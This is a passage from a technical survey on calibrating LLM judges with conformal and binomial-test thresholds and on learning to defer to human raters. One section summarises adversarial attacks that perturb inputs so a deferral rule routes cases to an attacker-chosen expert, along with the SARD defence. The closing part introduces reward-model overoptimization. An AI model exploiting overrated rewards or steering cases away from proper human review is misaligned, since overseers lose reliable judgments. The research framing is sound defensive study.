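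Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that conformal risk control can fail badly when the loss is not monotone. For some such losses, the expected value is arbitrarily close to the maximum *B*, whatever the target. Their simplest repair replaces each pair's loss with the highest value it takes at the current threshold or any stricter one. This makes the loss monotone, but it is useless for controlling the accepted error rate. A right verdict has a loss of 0.1 when the judge escalates everything, so the repair would give it that loss at every threshold. A single accepted error would then push the average above 0.1, so the rule would send every pair to people.

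### SCOPE

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, apply a conformal condition to the accepted error rate of language models that compare two answers. They choose the most lenient threshold at which

errors − α × accepted pairs ≤ −1

With a target error rate of 10%, each correct verdict adds 0.1 to a safety margin and each wrong one removes 0.9. The margin must be at least 1, which is meant to cover one new pair. Applying conformal risk control's condition to the loss in the previous section gives almost the same formula, with −0.9 in place of −1.

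At 300 accepted pairs, SCOPE's condition allows 29 errors. The running example has 25, so the threshold passes. If errors are evenly spaced between 300 and 400 accepted pairs, the most lenient threshold that passes accepts about 323 pairs, of which about 31 are wrong.

Badshah and colleagues also changed how they measure the judge's confidence. Language models often favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers show the judge each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities. If the judge gives an answer a probability of 90% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 70%. Measured confidence is therefore lower for pairs where the order affects the judgment.

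They tested four judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, three collections of human or human-checked preferences. For each benchmark, they drew 2,000 pairs without ties and randomly split them into equal calibration and test sets 1,000 times. With a 10% target, the error rate among accepted judgments averaged between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and benchmark. The acceptance rate varied far more, from 24.6% for the smallest judge on MT-Bench to 98.3% for a larger one on RewardBench.

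A naive baseline sets the threshold from the observed error rate, without any margin. Its average error rate reached 12.4% in one case. On MT-Bench, it accepted only 10.2% of pairs for the smallest judge, less than half of SCOPE's share. SCOPE's higher acceptance must come mostly from asking the judge about each pair in both orders, whereas the naive method used the judge's ordinary probabilities. On the same confidence scores, SCOPE's condition is stricter than the naive one, so it can't allow a more lenient threshold.

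### The gap in SCOPE's proof

SCOPE's stated guarantee is that, for any judge, the accepted error rate is at most α on average over calibration sets. The proof uses exchangeability to equate the new pair's expected loss with the average loss over all *n* + 1 pairs at the chosen threshold. But the rule chooses that threshold using only the labels of the *n* calibration pairs, so swapping the new pair with one of them could change the threshold. Because the threshold is fitted to the calibration pairs, their loss at that threshold tends to be lower than a new pair's. Conformal risk control avoids this problem with its ideal threshold and a monotone loss, but SCOPE's loss isn't monotone.

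A simple case shows that the guarantee can fail. Suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of pairs at every level of confidence. No threshold can bring the accepted error rate below 20%, so a rule that guaranteed 10% would have to escalate every pair. But the ten most confident verdicts in a calibration set are all correct with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. When this happens, the left side of SCOPE's condition is −1, so the condition holds and the judge decides some pairs alone. Over all possible calibration sets, 20% of the accepted verdicts are wrong, twice the target.

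Unlike this judge, the judges in the experiments had confidence scores that separated right from wrong verdicts reasonably well, and with 1,000 calibration pairs, chance had little effect on the choice of threshold. The tests are good evidence that SCOPE works for such judges, but they don't replace a proof for a judge whose confidence is uninformative. A developer may not know in advance which kind of judge they have.

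### Corrections based on stability

A valid proof has to account for how much the threshold depends on individual calibration pairs. Angelopoulos measures this dependence by removing one pair at a time and choosing the threshold again. He proves that the expected loss is at most α + β, where β bounds the average increase in loss that results from leaving out a pair. For the accepted error rate, he shows that

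β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

is large enough. *K* is the furthest that the threshold moves in the sorted list of pairs when one of them is removed, and E[K] is its average. With 500 calibration pairs and a 10% target, each place adds about 0.36 percentage points to β. The threshold moves little if the error rate rises clearly through 10% as the judge accepts more pairs. It can jump a long way if the error rate stays close to 10% over a long stretch of the list.

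Angelopoulos adds β directly to the accepted error rate. This seems to omit dividing β by the fraction of pairs the judge accepts, which is needed because β applies to the average over all pairs, including escalated ones. If the judge accepts 60% of pairs, a β of 0.6 percentage points allows the accepted error rate to exceed the target by one percentage point.

Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet photographs, using 1,000 labelled images and a target accuracy of 90% on accepted images. He estimated β by resampling the calibration data and got 0.006. Without correction, the average accuracy over 100 resamplings was slightly below 90%. Lowering the permitted error by the estimated β raised it to slightly above 90%. The correction was small, but the estimate of β has no guarantee of its own, and he leaves that problem for future work.

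Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, change the direction of the search. Their method starts at the safest threshold and moves towards bolder ones. It stops just before the average loss, with one worst-case loss added, first exceeds the target. A bolder threshold that happens to look good later in the list can't be chosen if any safer one failed. They prove that the expected loss is then at most

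α + Kε

where *K* now limits how quickly the loss can change with the threshold, and ε is the average distance the threshold moves when one calibration case replaces another. The extra term is still necessary, because chance can also favour the thresholds at the start of the search.

The test used answers to medical questions from the MedLFQA collection. GPT-3.5-Turbo had written the answers, and GPT-4o had split them into claims, which were checked against reference answers. The method removed claims with low confidence, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average loss stayed at or below the target at every level tested. The method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. The alternatives were conformal risk control with each loss made monotone and a testing procedure with a stricter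 kind of guarantee.

This result doesn't carry over directly to escalation. The theorem requires the loss to change gradually with the threshold, but the loss for a single pair jumps when the judge goes from escalating to accepting it. The share of false claims also jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim, so the theorem doesn't cover the medical test unless the losses are smoothed first. The search would also stop before accepting anything. With the loss that represents the accepted error rate, escalating everything already gives an average of exactly 10%, and adding one worst-case loss takes it over the limit. The paper mainly uses its method to limit how far a policy may move from a safe one, where the threshold affects the policy instead of the loss.

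Another approach avoids any assumption about stability by considering only a fixed list of *m* thresholds. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that the expected loss then exceeds the target by an amount on the order of √(log m / n), where *n* is the number of labelled pairs. For 100 thresholds and 500 pairs, this amount is 0.096 before any constant factor, which is nearly as large as the 10% target and would make the guarantee of little use. Reducing it to about 0.01 takes 50,000 pairs, 100 times as many.

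### Exact tests for each threshold

Jung and colleagues use a binomial test instead of a conformal condition. For each threshold, they calculate how likely the observed number of errors would be if the true error rate among accepted pairs were exactly at the limit. If the calibration pairs are independent, the number of errors among accepted pairs follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin, so they can calculate this probability exactly for any sample size.

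Suppose the true error rate is 10% and the judge accepts 300 pairs. We would expect 30 errors, but there is a 19% chance of seeing 25 or fewer. The developer sets a limit δ, here 10%, on the chance of approving a bad threshold. The chance of 22 or fewer errors is 7.0% and the chance of 23 or fewer is 10.2%, so a threshold passes only if it has at most 22 errors. The 25 errors in the running example satisfy SCOPE's condition but fail this test, because they are consistent with a true rate of up to about 10.8%.

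Testing many thresholds raises the chance of approving a bad one. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. With five thresholds, each test would have to meet a limit of 2%, and the errors allowed among 300 accepted pairs would fall from 22 to 19.

Jung and colleagues avoid this problem with *fixed-sequence testing*. They test the strictest threshold first, continue to more lenient ones, and stop at the first failure. They can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ. The thresholds after it add no risk, because they are tested only if this mistake has already happened. The developer has to fix the list of thresholds before looking at the labels.

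With the five thresholds from the risk–coverage table, the thresholds that accept 100 pairs with 2 errors and 200 pairs with 10 errors pass, and the search stops at 300 pairs. A finer list of thresholds would let it accept about 265. The list can't start too high, because even with no errors, a threshold has to accept at least 22 calibration pairs to pass. When the true error rate is 10%, the chance of 21 correct verdicts in a row is still 10.9%.

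The following table applies the three rules to the running example. It assumes evenly spaced errors between the counts in the risk–coverage table.

| Rule | What it aims to limit | Pairs accepted of 500 | Observed accepted error rate | Human judgments per 1,000 new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% set coverage | Errors as a share of all pairs, on average | 390 | 12.6% | 220 |
| SCOPE's condition | Accepted error rate, on average | 323 | 9.6% | 350 |
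| Binomial tests in sequence | Accepted error rate, for 90% of calibration sets | 265 | 7.2% | 470 |

The binomial tests require about 120 more human judgments per 1,000 pairs than SCOPE's condition. A larger calibration set narrows this difference. If the judge accepts 3,000 calibration pairs, the binomial test allows 278 errors, or 9.3%, compared with 7.3% for 300 pairs.

### Guarantees on average and for a single calibration set

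The last two rows of the table aim for different kinds of guarantee. A *guarantee in expectation* means that the error rate, averaged over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, is within the target. A *high-probability guarantee* means that the chosen threshold meets the target for all but a fraction δ of those sets.

Suppose 1,000 developers each collect their own 500 labelled pairs. Under a guarantee that the error rate among accepted judgments is at most 10% in expectation, half of the developers could have a rate of 11% if the other half had 9%. Under a high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.1, we would expect no more than about 100 of them to exceed 10%, but the guarantee doesn't limit how far they exceed it.

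A guarantee in expectation allows individual results to exceed the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues used conformal risk control to limit the share of tumour tissue that a model missed in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share missed was 9.87% against a target of 10%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the target. Part of this spread came from the limited number of test images. SCOPE's averages of 9.7% to 9.9% are also close to the limit, so many of its individual splits probably exceeded 10% too.

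Jung and colleagues tested each method on summaries from the TL;DR dataset, using 1,000 random splits and δ = 0.1. The next table shows how often each method met the 90% agreement target across those splits.

| Method | Acceptance rate | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accepting a confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set from the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
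| Three judges with binomial tests | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The success rate of 90.8% is close to the guaranteed 90%. Setting the threshold from the observed error rate without a margin met the target less than half the time, at nearly the same acceptance rate. The comparison somewhat favors the binomial tests, which also used two more judges and a better confidence score. The judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, which are now old, so the acceptance rate is a poor guide to current models. The success rate should hold for newer judges, because the binomial argument doesn't depend on how good the judge is.

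The confidence score, called Simulated Annotators, is computed by prompting the judge five times, each time with five examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095.

A high-probability guarantee is better for a developer who sets one threshold and uses it for millions of judgments, because the developer has only one calibration set and an average over other sets is of little use. A guarantee in expectation makes more sense if the developer often recalibrates with new labels, since the error rates from good and bad calibration sets can then average out.

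The judge that is wrong 20% of the time at every confidence level also shows the difference. If the first threshold accepts 22 calibration pairs, the binomial test passes only when all 22 verdicts are correct, which happens 0.7% of the time. The accepted error rate is still 20% in those cases, but the guarantee allows up to 10% of calibration sets to fail.

### When confidence does not track agreement

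Fixed-sequence testing accepts many pairs only if the judge's most confident verdicts are also its most reliable. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that people's agreement with GPT-4's verdicts did not always rise with its confidence, whether confidence was measured by the judge's ordinary probabilities or by Simulated Annotators. They grouped the verdicts by confidence and measured agreement in each group, using data from Jung and colleagues and another 500 examples from AlpacaEval.

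Jin and colleagues treat this as a threat to the guarantee, because Jung and colleagues assume that the error rate tends to rise as the threshold falls. But fixed-sequence testing doesn't need that assumption, because the first bad threshold has at most a 10% chance of passing, wherever it lies in the sequence. The acceptance rate suffers instead. Suppose the strictest threshold accepts 22 calibration pairs and the verdict on one of them is wrong. The test fails, the search stops, and people have to judge every pair, even if the next 200 verdicts are all correct.

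They fix this by learning a better order. They run the judge with many different subsets of the simulated annotators' examples and feed the resulting probabilities into a small neural network, which produces a new confidence score. Training penalizes the network unless verdicts that people agreed with score higher than verdicts they rejected by at least a margin γ.

Jin and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often the network will misorder new verdicts. The limit is the share of training comparisons that fall short of the margin, plus a term for the network's complexity. A larger margin reduces the complexity term but is harder to achieve in training, so the method adjusts the margin, γ, as it learns. They report that the learned score met target agreement levels more often than earlier scores, with competitive acceptance rates.

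The theorem covers the order of the verdicts but doesn't directly guarantee the error rate among accepted ones, so the developer still has to test each threshold. The network also needs labelled pairs for training, separate from those used for the tests. Running it can take a lot of computation. Five simulated annotators with five examples each give 155 possible subsets, and the method runs the judge on every subset for each new pair.

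### Adding a second threshold

A judge model may be uncertain only because it lacks a fact, which it could look up before handing the case to a person. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, built such a system for checking answers to factual questions. The judge first gives a verdict using only what it learned in training. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, the system searches the web and runs the judge again with the results. If the second verdict is also too uncertain, the judge abstains and marks the case for human review, which the researchers did not carry out.

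The system pools both kinds of accepted verdict and applies an exact binomial bound to their combined error rate. For a single pair of thresholds chosen in advance, the bound works as it does with one threshold, because the two thresholds fully determine which verdict the system accepts. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and a 20% error limit, about 45% of the TriviaQA questions needed no search.

Badshah and colleagues choose the thresholds using the calibration set instead of fixing them in advance. They try every combination of the uncertainty values in the set and keep the one that accepts the most cases within the bound. The proof doesn't cover this search. Pairs of thresholds have no natural order from strict to lenient, so fixed-sequence testing doesn't apply unless the developer decides beforehand which pairs to test and in what order.

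They also report a cautious version with a Bonferroni correction, which restores the guarantee but makes the test much stricter. With 500 calibration cases, there can be 250,000 combinations of the two thresholds. At δ = 0.1, a combination that accepts 300 cases could then have at most 7 errors, compared with 22 for a single test. If the developer fixed ten values for each threshold beforehand, there would be only 100 combinations, and the limit would be 14 errors.

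The developer could also split the labelled cases in half, search for a good combination on one half, and test it once on the other. The single test would need no correction, but at the same acceptance rate of 60%, it would use 150 accepted cases instead of 300.

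## Learning to defer: comparing the judge with the person

The tests in the previous section limit errors among the verdicts the judge gives alone, but they don't measure whether people do better than the judge on the pairs it hands over. Learning to defer compares the judge with people on every pair.

### The best possible rule

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derived the rule that gives a judge and a person the fewest errors between them. Let p_judge(x) be the chance that the judge's verdict on pair *x* is right, and p_person(x) the chance that the person's would be. If *c* is the cost of asking, measured in wrong verdicts, the rule is

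defer when p_person(x) − c > p_judge(x)

Keeping the pair has an expected loss of 1 − p_judge(x), and deferring it has an expected loss of 1 − p_person(x) + c. The rule selects the option with the lower expected loss.

Suppose the judge is 70% sure of a verdict, and a single rater matches the majority of a panel on 65% of pairs like this one. Chow's rule with a threshold of 80% would abstain, but asking the rater would lower the chance of a right verdict by five points and cost $2. The threshold is based only on that $2 and the $10 cost of an error, so it leaves out the rater's own errors. When those are included, the expected cost is $5.50 for asking the rater and $3 for accepting the judge's verdict. The rater would have to be right more than 90% of the time to be worth asking.

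Adding raters raises accuracy only slowly. If their errors are independent, the majority of three is right 71.8% of the time, barely better than the judge, and costs $6. Five raters reach 76.5% for $10.

*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) describes abstention as the special case of deferral with one expert and a constant cost. The two rules therefore differ most when human accuracy varies from pair to pair. In the running example, the judge makes 70 errors on the 200 pairs it is least sure about. The table shows the results if people are right on 65% of these pairs.

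| Pairs, from most to least confident | Judge's errors | People's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 301 to 400 | 27 | 35 |
| 401 to 500 | 43 | 35 |

If the developer escalates all 200 pairs, people make 70 errors, the same number as the judge, so the developer pays for 200 judgments without reducing errors. Deferring only the last 100 cuts the total from 95 errors to 87. But if each human judgment costs 0.2, even those 100 should stay with the judge, because people are only eight percentage points more accurate on them.

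Deferral can also conflict with the developer's 10% target. If the judge keeps the first 400 pairs, 13% of its own verdicts are wrong, although the judge and the people together make fewer errors than they would under the threshold rule. A developer has to decide whether the judge's own error rate or the combined rate matters.

### What counts as right

If the person's verdict defines the right answer, the person is never wrong, and the deferral rule becomes Chow's rule again. Comparing the judge with the person requires another reference, such as a panel's majority, an expert's verdict or an answer that a program can check. The choice of reference can change which of them looks better.

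If 60% of people prefer A to B, a judge that predicts this share exactly gives A a Bradley–Terry probability of 60%. If the reference is the majority view, the judge's verdict for A is certain to be right, while a rater drawn at random is right 60% of the time. A confidence threshold of 80% would still send this pair to the less accurate rater, because the judge's 60% is the chance that one person prefers A, not the chance that the majority does.

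Suppose people split 60/40 between two answers and the reference is one randomly chosen person's label. A judge that picks the more popular answer is right 60% of the time, while a second person agrees with the first only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). In general, if a share *p* of people prefer the more popular answer, a judge that picks it beats a random rater by (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is never negative. A single rater can therefore improve on the judge only where the judge has the split wrong or the rater has information the judge lacks. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) makes a similar point about classifiers in general, that an expert can outperform the best possible classifier only by having information the classifier lacks.

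Deferring to one person is therefore most useful when a specialist can check the facts. For pairs that people disagree on, a developer who wants the majority's preference needs a panel.

Measuring human accuracy also takes more labels than setting a threshold, because each training pair needs both a reference label and a separate verdict from the person being measured. That person shouldn't sit on the reference panel, because counting their own vote would inflate their measured accuracy. If three people vote by tossing coins, each agrees with the majority 75% of the time.

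### How accurate people are on the pairs they receive

People may be less accurate than usual on the cases that a judge finds hard. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) measured this difference on the task of deciding whether a photograph from an automatic camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. In existing data, individual volunteers matched the consensus label 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. The researchers set the system to defer about 1% of the photographs, on which the model was right only 57.7% of the time.

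They then recruited 198 people online and showed each one 80 deferred photographs, half of which the model had classified correctly. With no information about the model, participants were right 58.4% of the time. They may have had less practice than the original volunteers, but the photographs were also much harder. Participants were right on about 66% of the photographs the model got right and 51% of those it got wrong, so people and the model tended to fail on the same ones. Weighting these figures by the model's actual accuracy on deferred photographs gives a human accuracy of about 60%, only two points better than the model's.

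What participants knew about the deferral also changed their accuracy:

- When a message said that the model had deferred, but not what it had predicted, accuracy rose to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people expected a difficult image and concentrated harder.
- When participants saw the model's prediction, accuracy fell on average. On photographs that the model had got wrong, seeing the prediction alone lowered it to 41.9%, worse than guessing.
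- Correct predictions helped less than wrong ones hurt. Compared with no message, they added 5.1 points, while wrong predictions took away 8.7.

For preference labelling, this suggests telling raters that the judge was unsure but not showing them its verdict. The evidence is one experiment with a yes-or-no visual task, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact pattern will hold for other datasets or for experts. Still, a developer who estimates human accuracy from labels collected before the judge deferred any cases is likely to misestimate it.

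Deferring to an accurate person can also make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets, with a simulated person who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. They measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged as hateful or offensive than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the person. When the system used the answer of whichever had the higher estimated confidence, the gap was 0.449, about twice the classifier's.

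### Training a rule to defer

Neither probability in the deferral rule is known, so both have to be learned. Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer in 2018. Their model outputs a probability of deferring each case. The loss for that case is the classifier's loss times the probability of keeping it, plus the person's loss times the probability of deferring it.

Mozannar and Sontag extended this loss to more than two classes and showed that it can favour the wrong option, because it scores the classifier and the person on different scales. In their version, the classifier's loss is logarithmic and the person's is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A judge that is right 70% of the time, and always reports 70% confidence, has an average logarithmic loss of 0.61. A person who is right 65% of the time has an average loss of 0.35. The mixed loss therefore favours deferring to the person,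 although the judge makes fewer errors. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the loss instead favoured the classifier, which fitted its training data so closely that its own loss fell towards zero, and the system learned never to defer.

A simpler method trains one model to give the judge's verdict and another to predict whether the person will be right, then compares their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag combined the two in a single model by treating "defer" as an extra class. For a pair of answers, the model produces three scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities for A, B and "defer" that add up to one. The loss on a pair with reference label *y* is

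−log p(y) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

The first term rewards the model for predicting the reference label. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on pairs that the person got right.

Suppose that, across many pairs, A is the right answer 70% of the time and the person is right 65% of the time. On average, the loss gives A a weight of 0.70, B a weight of 0.30 and "defer" a weight of 0.65. The loss is lowest when each option's probability is its weight divided by the total of 1.65, which gives 42% for A, 18% for B and 39% for "defer". A has the highest probability, so the judge keeps the pair. If the person were right 80% of the time, "defer" would have 44% and A 39%, so the pair would go to the person. The general version of the loss can include a fee for asking the person. It gives each option a penalty that covers errors and any fee, then weights the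 option by how far its penalty is below the highest one.

On CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew half the classes, the single model and the expert together reached 70.12% accuracy, compared with 62.33% for the method with two separate models. Mozannar and Sontag also simulated a typical human annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time. With this annotator, the single model reached 96.3% and the separate models reached 95.1%, slightly below the annotator alone. But the single model sent 48% of the images to the annotator, while the separate models sent 21%. The experiment set no price on asking the annotator, so the comparison doesn't show which system a developer who pays for labels should prefer.

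The penalty a developer sets for asking a person can matter as much as the method. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) trained systems that can ask a person either for the final answer or for intermediate features of a case. On synthetic data, when the penalty for asking was less than 0.05 of the penalty for an error, the system left every final answer to a simulated person who was always right. The best possible rule would do much the same, so a developer who set the penalty this low would have a judge that makes few or no final decisions.

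### Estimating the person's accuracy

A model can choose the right option without giving a usable estimate of human accuracy. With Mozannar and Sontag's loss, that estimate is p(defer) / (1 − p(defer)). In the example above, it is 0.394 / 0.606, or 65%, which is correct. But the model can also produce a p(defer) above one half, and at 0.6 the estimated accuracy is 150%.

Verma and Nalisnick found accuracy estimates above 100% on 39.4% of test images in a CIFAR-10 simulation. After they capped these at 100%, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was 7.58 percentage points. A developer with a fee of 0.2 needs to know whether the person is at least 20 points better than the judge, so errors of this size can change the decision.

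Their alternative replaces the shared softmax with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each option. If *g* is the score for deferring, the person's part of the loss is log(1 + e^−g) when the person was right and log(1 + e^g) when they were wrong. The person's estimated accuracy is then 1 / (1 + e^−g), which always lies between 0 and 100%. The average gap fell to 3.01 points, and the system's overall accuracy across their experiments was comparable to or better than the softmax version's.

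Both methods train the judge and the deferral rule together, which lets the judge specialize in cases that the person finds hard. This helps when a person handles the rest, but it is risky for a reward model because reinforcement learning uses the model's scores on every output, including those that people would have judged well. The two-stage version, which keeps an existing judge fixed and trains only the deferral rule, is safer for reward models.

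### Several people, extra information and limited time

Labelling teams have many raters with different strengths, so the rule must also choose among them. It subtracts each rater's fee from their chance of being right, then compares the judge with the rater who scores highest. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) designed losses for this problem that cover both joint and two-stage training.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) showed that when each rater has a separate "defer" class, the softmax loss adds a reward for every expert who is right. If six of eight raters get a pair right, that pair influences training seven times as much as it would in an ordinary classifier. Easy pairs then dominate training, and pairs on which the choice between judge and rater is close count for less. One proposed repair rewards only the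 correct expert with the highest score, but it lowers the scores of the other experts who were right. As a result, the system can end up never choosing a specialist who is often right but rarely ranked first.

Their own method separates the quantities that the rule compares. One softmax estimates the probability of each answer, and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert estimates that expert's accuracy, so training one expert's output doesn't change the others. In comparisons on two image datasets and a tabular one, it was the only method that both stayed stable as the number of experts grew and improved on a classifier working alone every time.

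A rater's accuracy may also depend on what they can look up. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose both an expert and a source of information for that expert. The system makes this choice before seeing what the source contains. A source is worth buying if it reduces the expert's expected loss by more than its fee.

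For example, suppose a wrong verdict on a mathematics answer costs $50, a rater costs $2 and a worked solution costs $1. The judge is right 70% of the time, and the rater is right 65% of the time without the solution and 85% with it. The expected cost is $15 if the judge decides, $19.50 if the rater decides alone, and $10.50 if the rater decides with the solution. A rule that compared the judge only with the unaided rater would leave the verdict to the judge and miss the cheapest option.

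Training such a rule normally requires buying every source for every training case. Montreuil and colleagues reduce this expense by using as a reference one expert without extra information, whose errors they can observe on every case. Suppose this expert is wrong on 20% of cases, and a better-informed rater is wrong on 60% of those cases and 10% of the rest. The rater's overall error rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 20%. Only the 60% and the 10% have to be estimated from purchased cases.

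People's time is also limited, so *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) adds a cap on how many cases each expert can take. With a single pool of raters and a fixed number of judgments, it is best to defer the pairs on which people's advantage over the judge is largest. With several raters, the most accurate rater for one pair may be more useful on another.

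Suppose 50 mathematics pairs and 50 style pairs need a human verdict, and two raters can take 50 each. Rater 1 is right on 90% of mathematics pairs and 80% of style pairs, and rater 2 on 70% and 75%. Rater 1 is better at both, but should take all the mathematics pairs and leave the style pairs to rater 2. This split gives 82.5 correct verdicts on average, compared with about 79 if the pairs arrive in random order and rater 1 takes the first 50.

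In the Serengeti study, Bondi and colleagues directly limited the share of photographs deferred to people. They estimated that with a 1% limit, people would have to check about 1,000 photographs a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most three hours instead of 302.

### What consistency promises

The number of errors is hard to minimize directly, because a small change to the model usually leaves it unchanged, so training minimizes a smoother *surrogate loss* instead. Papers on learning to defer usually prove that their surrogate is *consistent*, meaning that as its average value approaches the lowest possible, the number of errors approaches that of the best possible rule. Mozannar and Sontag proved this for the loss with a "defer" class.

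The guarantee holds only if the model can represent any function, training reaches the minimum, and the average is over the distribution that produced the training data. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) points out that developers always search a restricted family of models, and uses a property called realizable consistency to account for this. A surrogate loss has this property if minimizing it leads to a solution without errors whenever some model in the family, together with the person, makes none. Mao and colleagues achieved this property for several experts, which earlier losses had not. Realizable consistency is of little use for preferences, because no system can make zero errors when people disagree about the reference label.

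A consistency bound is more informative, since it converts a gap in the surrogate loss into a gap in errors. For the standard two-stage loss without fees, Montreuil and colleagues prove in their work on advice that

excess errors ≤ 2√(excess surrogate loss)

where "excess" means the distance from the lowest possible value. If training ends 0.01 above the lowest surrogate loss, the bound allows 20 percentage points more errors than the best rule. To bring this down to two points, the gap must shrink to 0.0001. Actual results may be much better, but the bound doesn't guarantee it. It also doesn't say how many labels it takes to get that close.

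That requires a finite-sample bound. Mozannar and Sontag give one for a rule that directly minimizes errors on *n* labelled cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the family by no more than a sum of several terms. One of them is

2√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 500 pairs and δ = 0.1, this term alone is 10.9 percentage points. It falls to 1.1 points with 50,000 pairs. Other terms grow with the complexity of the models, and one of them also depends on how many cases the person gets wrong. If people are wrong on 35% of the 500 pairs, that term is as large as if there were only about 88 pairs. Mozannar and Sontag take this as evidence that learning to defer needs more data than learning to abstain. The bound applies to a rule that is impractical to compute, because the rule counts errors directly instead of using the surrogate.

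Both kinds of result compare a learned rule with the best one available, which may itself be wrong 15% of the time, so neither can guarantee that the judge's own error rate is below 10%. A developer can get that guarantee from a separate test after training. The developer uses the judge's estimated advantage over the person as a confidence score, and chooses a threshold for it by running the binomial tests on fresh labelled pairs. The tests can also cover the combined errors of the judge and people, if the fresh pairs have both a reference label and a separate human verdict. Chatrath and colleagues follow the same order for AI agents, choosing the cheapest oversight policy on one set of cases, freezing it, and testing it on another.

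### When the outputs change

The best deferral rule compares p_judge(x) with p_person(x) separately for each pair x, so a new mix of outputs doesn't change the rule as long as the judge stays the same and people would judge any given pair as before. But the learned estimates of p_judge(x) and p_person(x) fail where the new outputs overlap little with the old ones.

Suppose the next policy writes long bulleted lists, which are rare in the labelled pairs. The deferral model estimates that the judge is right on 85% of the pairs with these lists and people on 75%, so it leaves them all to the judge. If the true figures are 60% and 70%, it should have sent them all to people. The model can also make the opposite mistake. Raters may miss errors in long answers that they would have caught in short ones, and a model trained on short answers would then send them pairs on which they do worse than the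 judge. Deferral can fail in more ways than a threshold rule, which depends only on the estimate of the judge's accuracy.

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested for this kind of failure by adding noise and blur to medical images. Lowering the penalty for deferral should send more images to people, but with one learned method it sometimes sent fewer. Learned deferral could also hand people images the model had classified correctly and keep those it got wrong. Noise and blur are cruder than the changes a policy makes to its answers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about reward models.

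Human accuracy can change even when the outputs don't. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, model changes due to fatigue and cognitive biases by giving the deferral rule a record of the expert's recent successes and failures. They report that their method adapted better than earlier ones in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. Such a record takes time to build, because someone has to establish the right answers first, and it is also incomplete. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) has to learn from human feedback that arrives late and covers only some cases. If people see only the pairs that a rule defers, the developer never learns how accurately they would have judged the rest.

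The problem is most severe when someone designs inputs to mislead the rule. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied two attacks that make small changes to an input. One sends the input to any expert other than the best one, and the other sends it to an expert the attacker chooses, who might be a partner paid per case. Either attack can succeed without making the judge or any expert less accurate, because it targets the component that chooses between them.

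Their defence, SARD, trains the deferral rule against the worst change within a fixed distance of each training input. They report that existing systems were vulnerable to the attacks and that SARD resisted them in classification, regression and combined tasks. Its theoretical guarantee covers only changes within the chosen distance. A policy trained against a reward model has no such limit, because it can replace the whole text of any answer.

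## What optimization does to a calibrated threshold

Training favours answers that the reward model overrates, so the model's errors can become more common even if nobody attacks it. If the developer keeps the old threshold, the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong can rise far above its level on the calibration set.

### How training selects overrated answers

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates *n* answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied both this method and reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold one.

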